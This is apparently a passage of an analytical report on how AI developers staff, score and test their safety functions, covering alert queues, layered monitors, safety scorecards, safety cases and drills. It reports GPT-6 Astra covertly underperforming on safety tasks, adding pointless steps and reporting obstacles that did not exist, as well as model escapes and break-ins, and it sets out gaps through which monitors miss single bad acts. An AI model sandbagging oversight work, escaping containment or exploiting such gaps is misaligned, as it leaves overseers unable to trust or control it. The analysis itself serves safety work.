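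Safety researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The team got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to New Yorker reporting summarised by Tech Brew. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare. OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after its two leaders left.

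That 20% is different from the roughly 20% that OpenAI's monitoring adds to the inference compute it covers, a figure reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that the monitoring figure isn't 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If a company used 30% of its computing power for monitored inference, for example, the monitors would add 6% to its total.

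| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 373 people, about 3.4% | Staff at four developers, March 2026 | Public profiles, websites and news |
| 119 people | Staff at Anthropic, March 2026 | The same search |
| About 30, then about 16 | OpenAI researchers on AGI safety, 2024 | A former employee's estimate |
| 20% pledged, 1–2% received | OpenAI's computing power, for one team | A public pledge, then press reporting |
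| About 20% extra | Inference that OpenAI monitors, August 2026 | OpenAI's estimate |

An outsider can't tell from these figures whether an alert at three in the morning reaches somebody who can act on it. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Two seats would need about ten people, or 8% of the staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic.

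### When alerts pile up

Suppose one reviewer can clear ten alerts an hour and eight arrive. That sounds comfortable, but alerts come at irregular times and some take longer than others, so a queue forms. In the simplest model, where both the arrivals and the handling times are random, the average number of hours an alert stays open is

1 ÷ (alerts the reviewer can clear per hour − alerts arriving per hour)

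When eight alerts arrive an hour, the average alert stays open for half an hour, of which only six minutes is work. Increasing arrivals by 19%, to 9.5 an hour, quadruples that time to two hours. At ten an hour, the queue grows without limit.

In this model, when eight alerts arrive an hour, 37% stay open longer than OpenAI's 30-minute limit for serious alerts. The share rises to 78% when 9.5 arrive an hour.

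A better detector can therefore slow the response enough to do harm. Suppose the current detector catches 70% of dangerous actions and raises eight alerts an hour, while a more sensitive one catches 90% and raises 9.5. If a response is useful only within half an hour, the first detector leads to a useful response for 44% of dangerous actions and the second for only 20%. Someone who tested the detectors without the response process would recommend the second.

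Slower work has the same effect. If eight alerts arrive each hour and the reviewer clears nine an hour instead of ten, the average alert stays open for an hour instead of half an hour. The reviewer could slow down this much because they are tired, training a new colleague, or answering an outside assessor's questions.

A second reviewer doubles the salary bill, but with 9.5 alerts an hour, two reviewers sharing one queue cut the average response time from two hours to less than eight minutes. That speed depends on each reviewer having nothing to review about half the time, which may look wasteful to a manager who needs to save money.

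Sorting the alerts by urgency takes fewer resources. If one alert in 19 is urgent and the reviewer drops everything else for it, urgent alerts stay open for about six minutes on average. The others stay open only slightly longer than before, 126 minutes instead of 120. This works only if a person or system ranks the alerts correctly, and OpenAI's responders misjudged the June alert.

Real alerts arrive less evenly than this model assumes. Hundreds of agents breaking into a system together could set off hundreds of alerts within minutes. A good responder might close many of them at once by stopping the run, but a team staffed for an average hour could spend the critical half hour working out that the alerts are related.

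### Short tests and departing staff

The evidence on whether safety staff get enough time is patchy. In April 2025, one of OpenAI's testing partners said it had relatively little time to check the o3 model for deceptive behaviour. That month, OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1.

That is weak evidence of OpenAI's current practice. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI acknowledges that this slows releases. It also creates work, because people have to assemble the evidence for each review and others have to question it. If OpenAI adds reviews faster than it adds qualified staff, the queueing problem will appear there too.

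The most detailed recent inside account comes from David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. Robinson resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports Robinson's view that the company takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". Robinson wants developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where layers of redundancy and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes Robinson as saying that developers currently have "far less redundancy and rigor".

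The essay's most specific complaint is about expertise. In extracts reproduced by thezvi, Robinson wrote of never having knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. One employee can't know everyone's background at a large company, but Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism correct and said AI safety hadn't adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. People from those fields couldn't say how often a new model will evade its monitor, but they know how to hand over an unresolved problem at the end of a shift and how to investigate a near miss, and either skill might have helped in June.

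Staff continuity also looks weak. After three and a half years, Robinson was among the longest-serving people at OpenAI. Fast hiring may partly explain this, but experienced safety staff have also left. Mint reports that the safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had left earlier and that three researchers were dismissed for breaking rules on sensitive information. Anthropic has had departures too, including Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher who resigned in February 2026 and described constant pressure to set aside what matters most (Tech Brew, 2026). When the person who drafted a framework leaves, the company loses someone who remembers why its rules were written.

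As for authority, Robinson felt obliged to stay and fight for a change in thinking, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. Robinson had a formal part in every major launch but apparently couldn't slow the launches down. This evidence comes from someone who had decided to leave, and it concerns the general culture, so it is weaker than a record of managers refusing to act on a particular warning. OpenAI's own account of the ignored June alert is better evidence of that kind.

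OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also pointed to its work with outside evaluators and to better real-time monitoring. The pauses of 2026 support the first part, but neither part does much to address the complaint about expertise.

Robinson also criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. This moves some of the safety work from before a release to after it, so the company can manage with fewer evaluators but needs more people ready to respond at unpredictable times.

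Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, now regrets helping to spread the idea. He accepts that some lessons come only from experience, but objects to shipping products with known flaws when doing so teaches nothing new. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the approach had been a massive success, and that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this from releasing them. Both views seem partly right. A release can reveal things that tests miss, but people need time to study what went wrong before they turn to the next launch.

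More staff can't solve everything on Robinson's list. In a later interview, Robinson called alignment a science problem and said the obstacle is a lack of knowledge about how to do it, rather than a lack of resources or effort. Extra people could look for the answer, but a company can't schedule the discovery as it would a round of tests.

### AI in place of safety staff

Some safety work is already far too large for people to do. When Anthropic looked for past incidents, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. At ten transcripts an hour, people would have needed about 460 working years, more than everyone in Glass.ai's count could do in a year. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

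In October 2026, OpenAI described how its monitoring reduces what people have to read. Its first-stage detectors use little compute and are tuned to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. A second model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the case still looks suspicious, an investigating agent can review the whole history and run code in a sealed environment. For sensitive workloads, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

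This can solve the problem of the over-sensitive detector, because most false alarms never reach the human queue. But a real alarm has to get through every stage. If each of the three later stages passes on 95% of real problems, 14% of the real problems the detectors flagged never reach a person.

The detectors may also overlook new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI is still checking this, and meanwhile it sends a random 5% of the traffic the detectors don't flag to the second stage. A single bad action that they miss has a 5% chance of being sampled, but if a model repeats the behaviour 45 times, the chance of sampling at least one case is 90%. The sample is therefore useful for finding repeated misbehaviour but unlikely to stop a single disastrous act.

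OpenAI's safeguards for two older models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, still relied on human work. Testers spent about 1,000 hours marking unsafe conversations about biological risks, roughly six months' work for one person. In a simulation using a monitor that reasons about OpenAI's content rules, the models declined 98.7% of risky prompts. The simulation left out people who rephrase a blocked request and try again, so OpenAI kept some human monitoring. If each attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of success, a user would have an even chance of getting through within 53 attempts.

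How well AI monitoring works also depends on the model it watches. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. A monitor that did well on one model may therefore do worse on the next, and the same 20% of extra computing power then provides less protection. For this reason, OpenAI tests monitorability during training and before deployment.

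The AI doing the safety work may also do it badly. OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes added pointless steps to safety and alignment tasks, dropped solutions that worked, or reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks described as either capabilities research or safety research. It completed about 16% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the capabilities version and about 10% for the safety version, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the original sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

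The researcher Marcus Williams sees no evidence of a strategy and suggests more simply that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing them openly. Either way, a developer that uses one model to speed up all its research would give its safety teams less help than its capabilities teams. On this test, safety work got less than two-thirds as much help, but scores were low under both descriptions, so the ratio may be quite different on other tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't behave this way, so a developer can't assume that an AI assistant that was reliable on safety work will stay reliable after an upgrade.

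When a developer replaces human staff with copies of one model, the copies also share the same blind spots. Underperformance would be harder to notice in some jobs than in others. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its sandboxes to test whether they hold. If a model tried less hard because it recognised the exercise as safety work, it might miss a way out that it would find during an ordinary task, and the sandbox would look stronger than it is. To check for this, OpenAI could have skilled people attack the same sandbox, or give the models the same exercise without describing it as safety research.

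## How to find out which function is the limiting one

If AI testers can make a sandbox look stronger than it is, even the company that owns it may not know how weak it is. Outsiders know even less and mostly have to rely on what the company publishes. Two groups have turned this material into scores, which are a convenient place to start looking for a weak function.

### Two scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and each decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

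| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Of the other six companies, Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

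The domains only partly match the four safety functions. Risk assessment is close to evaluation, and governance has its own domain, but staffing doesn't. The institute acknowledges that it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this, so a company could have very poor security and still get a C+. The evidence also stops at June 3, 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

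The institute's written recommendations are more useful than its grades for finding a weak function. It recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company, and that it stop letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Someone inside either company could check these points in an afternoon.

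The other scorecard, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, is the study of twelve companies' frameworks in which Anthropic came top with 34%. OpenAI got 33%, and Google DeepMind got 20%. To get these totals, Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, took weighted averages within four areas (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance), and weighted the areas equally. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 51%. The study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so it doesn't reflect the changes of February 2026.

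SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute rates Meta well below it. Stelling and colleagues explain that they assessed only what the frameworks commit each company to do, while other scorecards also count things like published research.

### When a high score cancels a low one

Both groups average across areas, so a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. Statisticians call this compensability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) illustrates it with two imaginary countries, scored on inequality, environmental damage, income per person and unemployment. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although their living conditions would be very different.

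One remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores together and takes the fourth root. The first country then gets 2.14, while the second still gets 6. Adding a point to one of the first country's low scores raises its geometric mean by 19%, compared with 4% for the second country, so the first has more reason to work on its weaknesses.

Now take two AI developers. One scores 80 for evaluation, governance and staffing but 20 for security. The other scores 55 for all four.

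| Rule | 80, 80, 80, 20 | 55, 55, 55, 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65 | 55 |
| Geometric mean | 57 | 55 |
| Minimum | 20 | 55 |

The lopsided developer scores much higher on the arithmetic mean and slightly higher on the geometric mean, but much lower on the minimum. It would still lead on the arithmetic mean with a security score of zero, because its average would be 60. It would fall behind on the geometric mean if its security score dropped below about 18.

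Real scores cancel out too. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from a B in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, to a C+ in July 2026. Its grades for current harms, safety frameworks and existential safety each rose by one step, and its overall score barely moved, from 2.67 to 2.66. Anyone who read only the total would have missed a decline in the area closest to evaluation. (The institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, so the grading may explain part of the change.)

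In SaferAI's study, which company comes first depends on the rule used to combine the scores. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 in the four areas, and OpenAI scored 32, 28, 38 and 35. Anthropic leads on the arithmetic mean, but OpenAI leads on the geometric mean, by 33.0 to 32.4, and on the minimum, by 28 to 21. The companies are so close that I wouldn't read much into either order.

Which rule for combining scores makes sense depends on whether the parts can replace each other, as with the series and parallel formulas. Stelling and colleagues allow substitution within some criteria, so a company with weak internal evaluations can still get full marks if it commits to robust external ones. Averaging scores for governance and risk identification is harder to defend, because good committees can't act on a risk that nobody has identified.

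*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Restricting access to a model can reduce the burden on its monitors, but the failure of a critical barrier may open a route to harm that no improvement elsewhere can close. The paper therefore says that using a single number to rate the adequacy of a company's controls needs justification, and that some areas may need several separate criteria.

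A scoring method that rules out compensation can still miss a weak function. The OECD also describes methods that compare two candidates area by area and count who wins more often. The size of each win doesn't matter, so a huge lead in one area can't make up for a loss in another. By this count, the lopsided developer beats the even one by three areas to one, however bad its security is.

None of these totals estimates the chance of harm. A score of 80 for governance doesn't mean that governance works 80% of the time, and the function with the lowest score may matter little on the route in question.

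### How much each part matters

Engineers find out how much each part matters by changing one part at a time in a fault tree or an event tree and recalculating the total risk. A fault tree traces a harm back to the failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a triggering event, such as an agent trying to leave its sandbox, and branches on whether each safeguard works or fails.

Borgonovo (2022) gives the formulas for the usual importance measures. Let F be the chance of harm as things stand, F(failed) the chance if one part has definitely failed, and F(perfect) the chance if that part never fails. Then

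Birnbaum importance = F(failed) − F(perfect)

Risk achievement worth = F(failed) ÷ F

Risk reduction worth = F ÷ F(perfect)

Birnbaum importance is also how many percentage points the total risk falls when the part's own failure rate falls by one percentage point. Here are all three measures for two earlier examples: the chain from evaluation to safeguards, which fails 46% of the time, and the sandbox with monitoring behind it, which lets through 4.4% of harmful actions.

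| Part | Own failure rate | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: evaluation | 40% | 0.90 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Chain: governance | 5% | 0.57 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Chain: safeguards | 5% | 0.57 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Monitored sandbox: sandbox | 10% | 0.44 | 10 | No limit |
| Monitored sandbox: detector | 20% | 0.07 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Monitored sandbox: response | 30% | 0.08 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

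Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) applied the two "worth" measures to the safety functions of nuclear plants for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They recommended risk reduction worth for choosing what to improve and risk achievement worth for choosing what to keep reliable.

In the chain, risk reduction worth singles out evaluation, because perfect evaluation would cut the risk by more than three quarters, while perfect governance would hardly change it. Every part has the same risk achievement worth, because a series fails if any part does, so that measure can't identify the limiting function. Risk reduction worth is therefore the closest of the three measures to a test for it.

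Risk reduction worth needs some care when functions back each other up. A perfect sandbox would stop every harmful action on its route, so the sandbox's risk reduction worth has no upper limit. But nobody can buy a perfect sandbox, so a manager should recalculate the risk using the improvement the budget would buy. The sandbox's risk achievement worth of 10 is more useful in practice. It means that if someone opens a network connection by mistake, the risk on this route rises tenfold.

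Politecnico di Milano's *Importance Measures* (2025), a set of lecture slides, distinguishes parts whose failures contribute a lot to the risk from parts that are important for preventing harm. A very reliable sandbox might belong only to the second group. Because it would seldom appear in incident reports, a company looking for savings might cut its maintenance.

NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* points out that different importance measures give different insights. In the nuclear industry, a panel of experts makes the final decision about which equipment counts as important. An AI developer would need such a panel even more, because its numbers are less reliable.

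The table omits staffing because it affects several parts at once, but an analyst can give it its own row. In the earlier example, two safeguards share a pool of engineers and fail together 2% of the time. If no week were short-staffed, that rate would fall to 0.25%, which gives staffing a risk reduction worth of 8. If every week were short-staffed, it would rise to 9%. An analysis that lists only the two safeguards would miss the effect of staffing.

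Fault trees also leave out feedback loops, such as the one between an evaluation team's findings and its budget. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which includes them. The analyst maps who controls what and the feedback they get, then looks for unsafe control actions, such as an order to stop that comes too late. One hazard in the paper is that a model's safeguards don't match its real capabilities. Someone or something then has to notice the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

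This method can find problems that examining each part separately would miss. For example, evaluators might finish a sound test on schedule and engineers might follow the security standard they were given, but the result might take a week to get from one team to the other. The method doesn't produce a ranking.

### The numbers a developer would need

To fill in the importance table with real figures, a developer would need to know how often each safeguard is challenged, how often it fails, and which other safeguards fail on the same occasion. For monitoring, it would also need the time from each alert to the end of the run and a record of who was on duty. It has to count successes as well as failures, since Anthropic's six break-ins are much more informative alongside the 141,006 runs it searched than alone.

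Few developers can have much of this evidence yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on how well controls work for frontier AI as severely limited.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the frequency of a triggering event, times the probability that the whole sequence leading to harm follows, times the size of the harm. Breaking the sequence into steps can reveal bottlenecks, where one AI capability makes the whole sequence possible and a safeguard would help most.

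Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. For one attack, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the other estimates for attacks with AI, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. A simulation then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

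AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models often predicted a smaller effect than the humans did. The report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and the AI systems it assessed are also now a year old.

These models describe attackers and damage, so they can't identify a developer's weakest function. But they could supply a missing estimate of how much harm follows when evaluators miss a capability or a safeguard fails. The same report criticises frameworks built on "if-then" rules because they measure capability instead of risk, and so can't show how much a safeguard reduces risk or whether it is enough.

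*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no agreement on the best method for modeling AI risk, although the EU's code of practice calls for companies to use the "state of the art". Methods from nuclear power assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is hard for a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything. Bayesian networks, in which the chance of one event depends on others, could represent shared causes such as a rushed release. But they get hard to compute as they grow, and experts struggle to estimate all the connections well.

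Rough ranges may be enough to identify the limiting function. If evaluators catch between 40% and 70% of dangerous capabilities, and leaders act on 85% to 95% of the findings, evaluation is weaker wherever the true figures fall within those ranges. If leaders instead act on 60% to 95%, the ranges overlap and either function could be weaker. The developer should then learn more about how its leaders respond before paying for a second evaluation team.

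### The claim that everything rests on

A safety case can help find a weak function without any probabilities. Its author makes a main claim, such as that a model can't cause severe harm when staff use it, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A reader can then ask how much of the argument would still hold if a smaller claim were false.

Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. According to its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

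The first part is a single point of failure for the whole argument, because both test results in the second part depend on it. If the first part is right, the model is safe as long as it lacks either ability, so one of the two results could be wrong. But if a model can do severe harm without much stealth, it doesn't matter that this one isn't stealthy.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) focuses on this claim and looks for cases of severe harm that needed no stealth. In two such cases, a single change got past ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost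 the firm over $460 million.

The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, because the loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both cases were also accidents, and causing such damage on purpose might have been harder. CrowdStrike is still a good counterexample to the idea that ordinary oversight prevents humans from causing severe harm. The reviewers found little support for that idea beyond a short paragraph of analogy.

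Finding this took six people about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and praised it for setting out its argument more openly than most developers. But they couldn't tell what it counted as severe harm, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on the model's release, which is the most important question for governance because even an excellent safety case doesn't protect people if nobody consults it.

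The reviewers also considered harm that begins with an earlier model. Staff who rely too much on AI might let their safety systems decay, and a later model could then exploit the gaps. A safety case that covers one model at a time would probably miss this.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues mention a further problem with long arguments when they discuss attempts to put numbers on safety cases. High confidence in the main claim requires even higher confidence in every claim beneath it. If the main claim needs ten independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. For that chance to reach 95%, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely.

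Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers generally use safety cases. In aerospace and other dangerous industries, engineers start the safety case alongside the design and update it until the system is retired. Most safety cases for frontier AI appear only when the model is ready for release, and their main argument is that tests have found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in testing, when its safety comes from years of careful design decisions. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms what its writers had already decided.

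A safety case based only on tests before release relies almost entirely on evaluation, so evaluation is almost by definition the limiting function. Such a case would also have missed the main incidents of 2026, which happened during training and testing. At least one developer had started earlier, since OpenAI had a safety case for the training run that escaped in September. A reader looking for a missing claim could have noticed before the run that none of the safety case's published assumptions covered stopping the model.

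### Testing the programme as a whole

A developer can also test its functions together. In 2026 METR, an outside group, tested one safeguard, OpenAI's internal monitoring, and found gaps. The tests below would cover more of the programme, and most need no new technology.

In an unannounced drill, a few senior people arrange for a harmless program to behave like an escaping agent. The program might scan the internal network and try to contact an outside address that the organisers control. The staff on call don't know about the drill. The organisers record when the detector raises an alert, when somebody acknowledges it, when somebody decides to stop the run, and when the run actually stops.

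The longest of these gaps is the place to look for the limiting function. The drill has to be timed until the program stops. In OpenAI's September escape, someone acknowledged the alert within minutes but the run went on for hours, so a drill that ended with the acknowledgement would have counted as a success.

The organisers can learn more by repeating the drill at different times. If staff stop the program in 15 minutes on a quiet Tuesday but take two hours on the night before a release, the company probably has a staffing problem. If both drills stall while people look for someone who can approve the stop, the problem is who has the authority to approve it.

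Drills interrupt busy staff, and a realistic one may have to halt valuable work. Staff who get used to drills may also mistake a real alert for a drill, much as OpenAI's responders mistook real scanning for part of a hacking test. The company can reduce this danger by requiring staff to stop the run first and ask afterwards whether it was a drill.

Evaluation needs a different test, because nothing alerts the developer when evaluators miss a capability. A developer could train several models to have a hidden but harmless ability, such as solving an unusual kind of puzzle only when a request contains a certain phrase, and see how many the evaluators find. If they find 12 out of 20, their estimated success rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Planted abilities may also be easier to find than real ones, since the people planting them and the people searching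 for them tend to think of the same things.

The same approach works for governance. Someone could put a serious error into a draft safety report, such as a test result that doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it, and see whether the reviewers object. The organisers would have to reveal the error before anyone made a real decision based on the report.

A developer with two evaluation teams can estimate how many dangerous capabilities both have missed, without planting any for them to find. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch and mark some, return them to the lake, and see what share of the next catch is marked. If each team finds 60 dangerous capabilities and 45 of these are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 60 ÷ 45 = 80. Together the teams have found 75, so they seem to have missed about five.

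That estimate is too low if some capabilities are harder to find than others. Two teams would get the figures above, on average, if there were really 100 capabilities, half easy to find and half hard, with the earlier example's miss rates of 10% and 70%. They would have missed 25 capabilities, five times the estimate. Overlap between the teams' findings can therefore show that they have missed something, but not that they have found nearly everything.

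To test whether one safeguard backs up another, a developer can copy the system into a closed environment with fake targets, have people or models attack it, and repeat the attack with one layer switched off at a time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed when only the sandbox is on, and 100 of 1,000 succeed when only the monitor is on. If the two fail independently, about ten of 1,000 should succeed when both are on. If 50 do, the monitor is a much weaker backup than it seemed when tested alone.

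The test can also reveal a layer that adds nothing. If switching off a classifier doesn't change how many attacks succeed, either the other layers already stop everything it would catch or it isn't working. The containment has to be stronger than the layers under test. OpenAI's July run, with its classifiers and several other safeguards off, was in effect a removal test, though nobody had planned it as one, and its containment failed.

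Near misses provide evidence that no drill can, because nobody designed them. For each one, the developer should record which safeguards failed, which one finally worked, and how much time was left. A function that often appears among the failures is weak. One that often stops the harm at the last moment may be the one whose loss would be most dangerous, even if it has never failed.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators would need, including logs of the agent's activity, documents about the system and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, so developers should keep it and give it to investigators on request. The proposal focuses on the causes of an agent's behaviour, so to compare safety functions, a developer would also have to record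 who saw each warning and what they decided.

Sometimes the records of a failure won't point to any one part. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users too much, OpenAI suggested that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. Reviewers looking for the single worst change might have blamed the wrong one.

### How much the evidence can prove

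Tests are much better at finding a weak function than at proving that a function is strong. If a safeguard passes 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. A safeguard with that failure rate would pass all 100 trials about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the developer can't rule it out with 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

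The trials also have to be independent. If the 100 trials are ten near-identical runs of each of ten situations, they may give little more information than ten trials, and the limit could rise to about 26%. A company that holds four successful drills in a year can't rule out a failure rate of 53%. But a single failed drill can show that the stop switch doesn't work, so drills are worth holding even when there are too few to estimate the failure rate well.

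Test results also stop applying when the company changes its model, staff or software, so a developer that releases a new model every few months may never collect 3,000 relevant trials of the same setup.

Outsiders face a bigger obstacle, because they see companies' documents more than their practice. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without the model report its framework had led people to expect. Companies may also be disclosing less than before. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that AI companies' average score in an academic transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies.

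Employees can find out more than outsiders, and more easily. An engineer can ask the person on call whether they could stop a training run tonight without anyone's permission, and when somebody last tried. An auditor can trace an old alert through the records. Outsiders can ask the company how many drills it held last year, how many went wrong and how long the slowest one took. A company that reports some failures is more believable than one that reports none, because a year of realistic drills with no problems would be surprising.

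Publishing these figures would create a problem, because people change their behaviour to suit a measure. If a company rewards quick acknowledgement of alerts, staff will learn to click the button quickly, whether or not they have read the alert. If a scorecard averages its areas, the cheapest way for a company to raise its grade is to publish another policy, and it can leave the expensive security work for later. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public scores may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

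A minimum score for each area would make that harder, and so would measuring the full time from alert to stop instead of just one step. A developer could also let an outside assessor choose the date and scenario of each drill, so that the people on call can't prepare for it.
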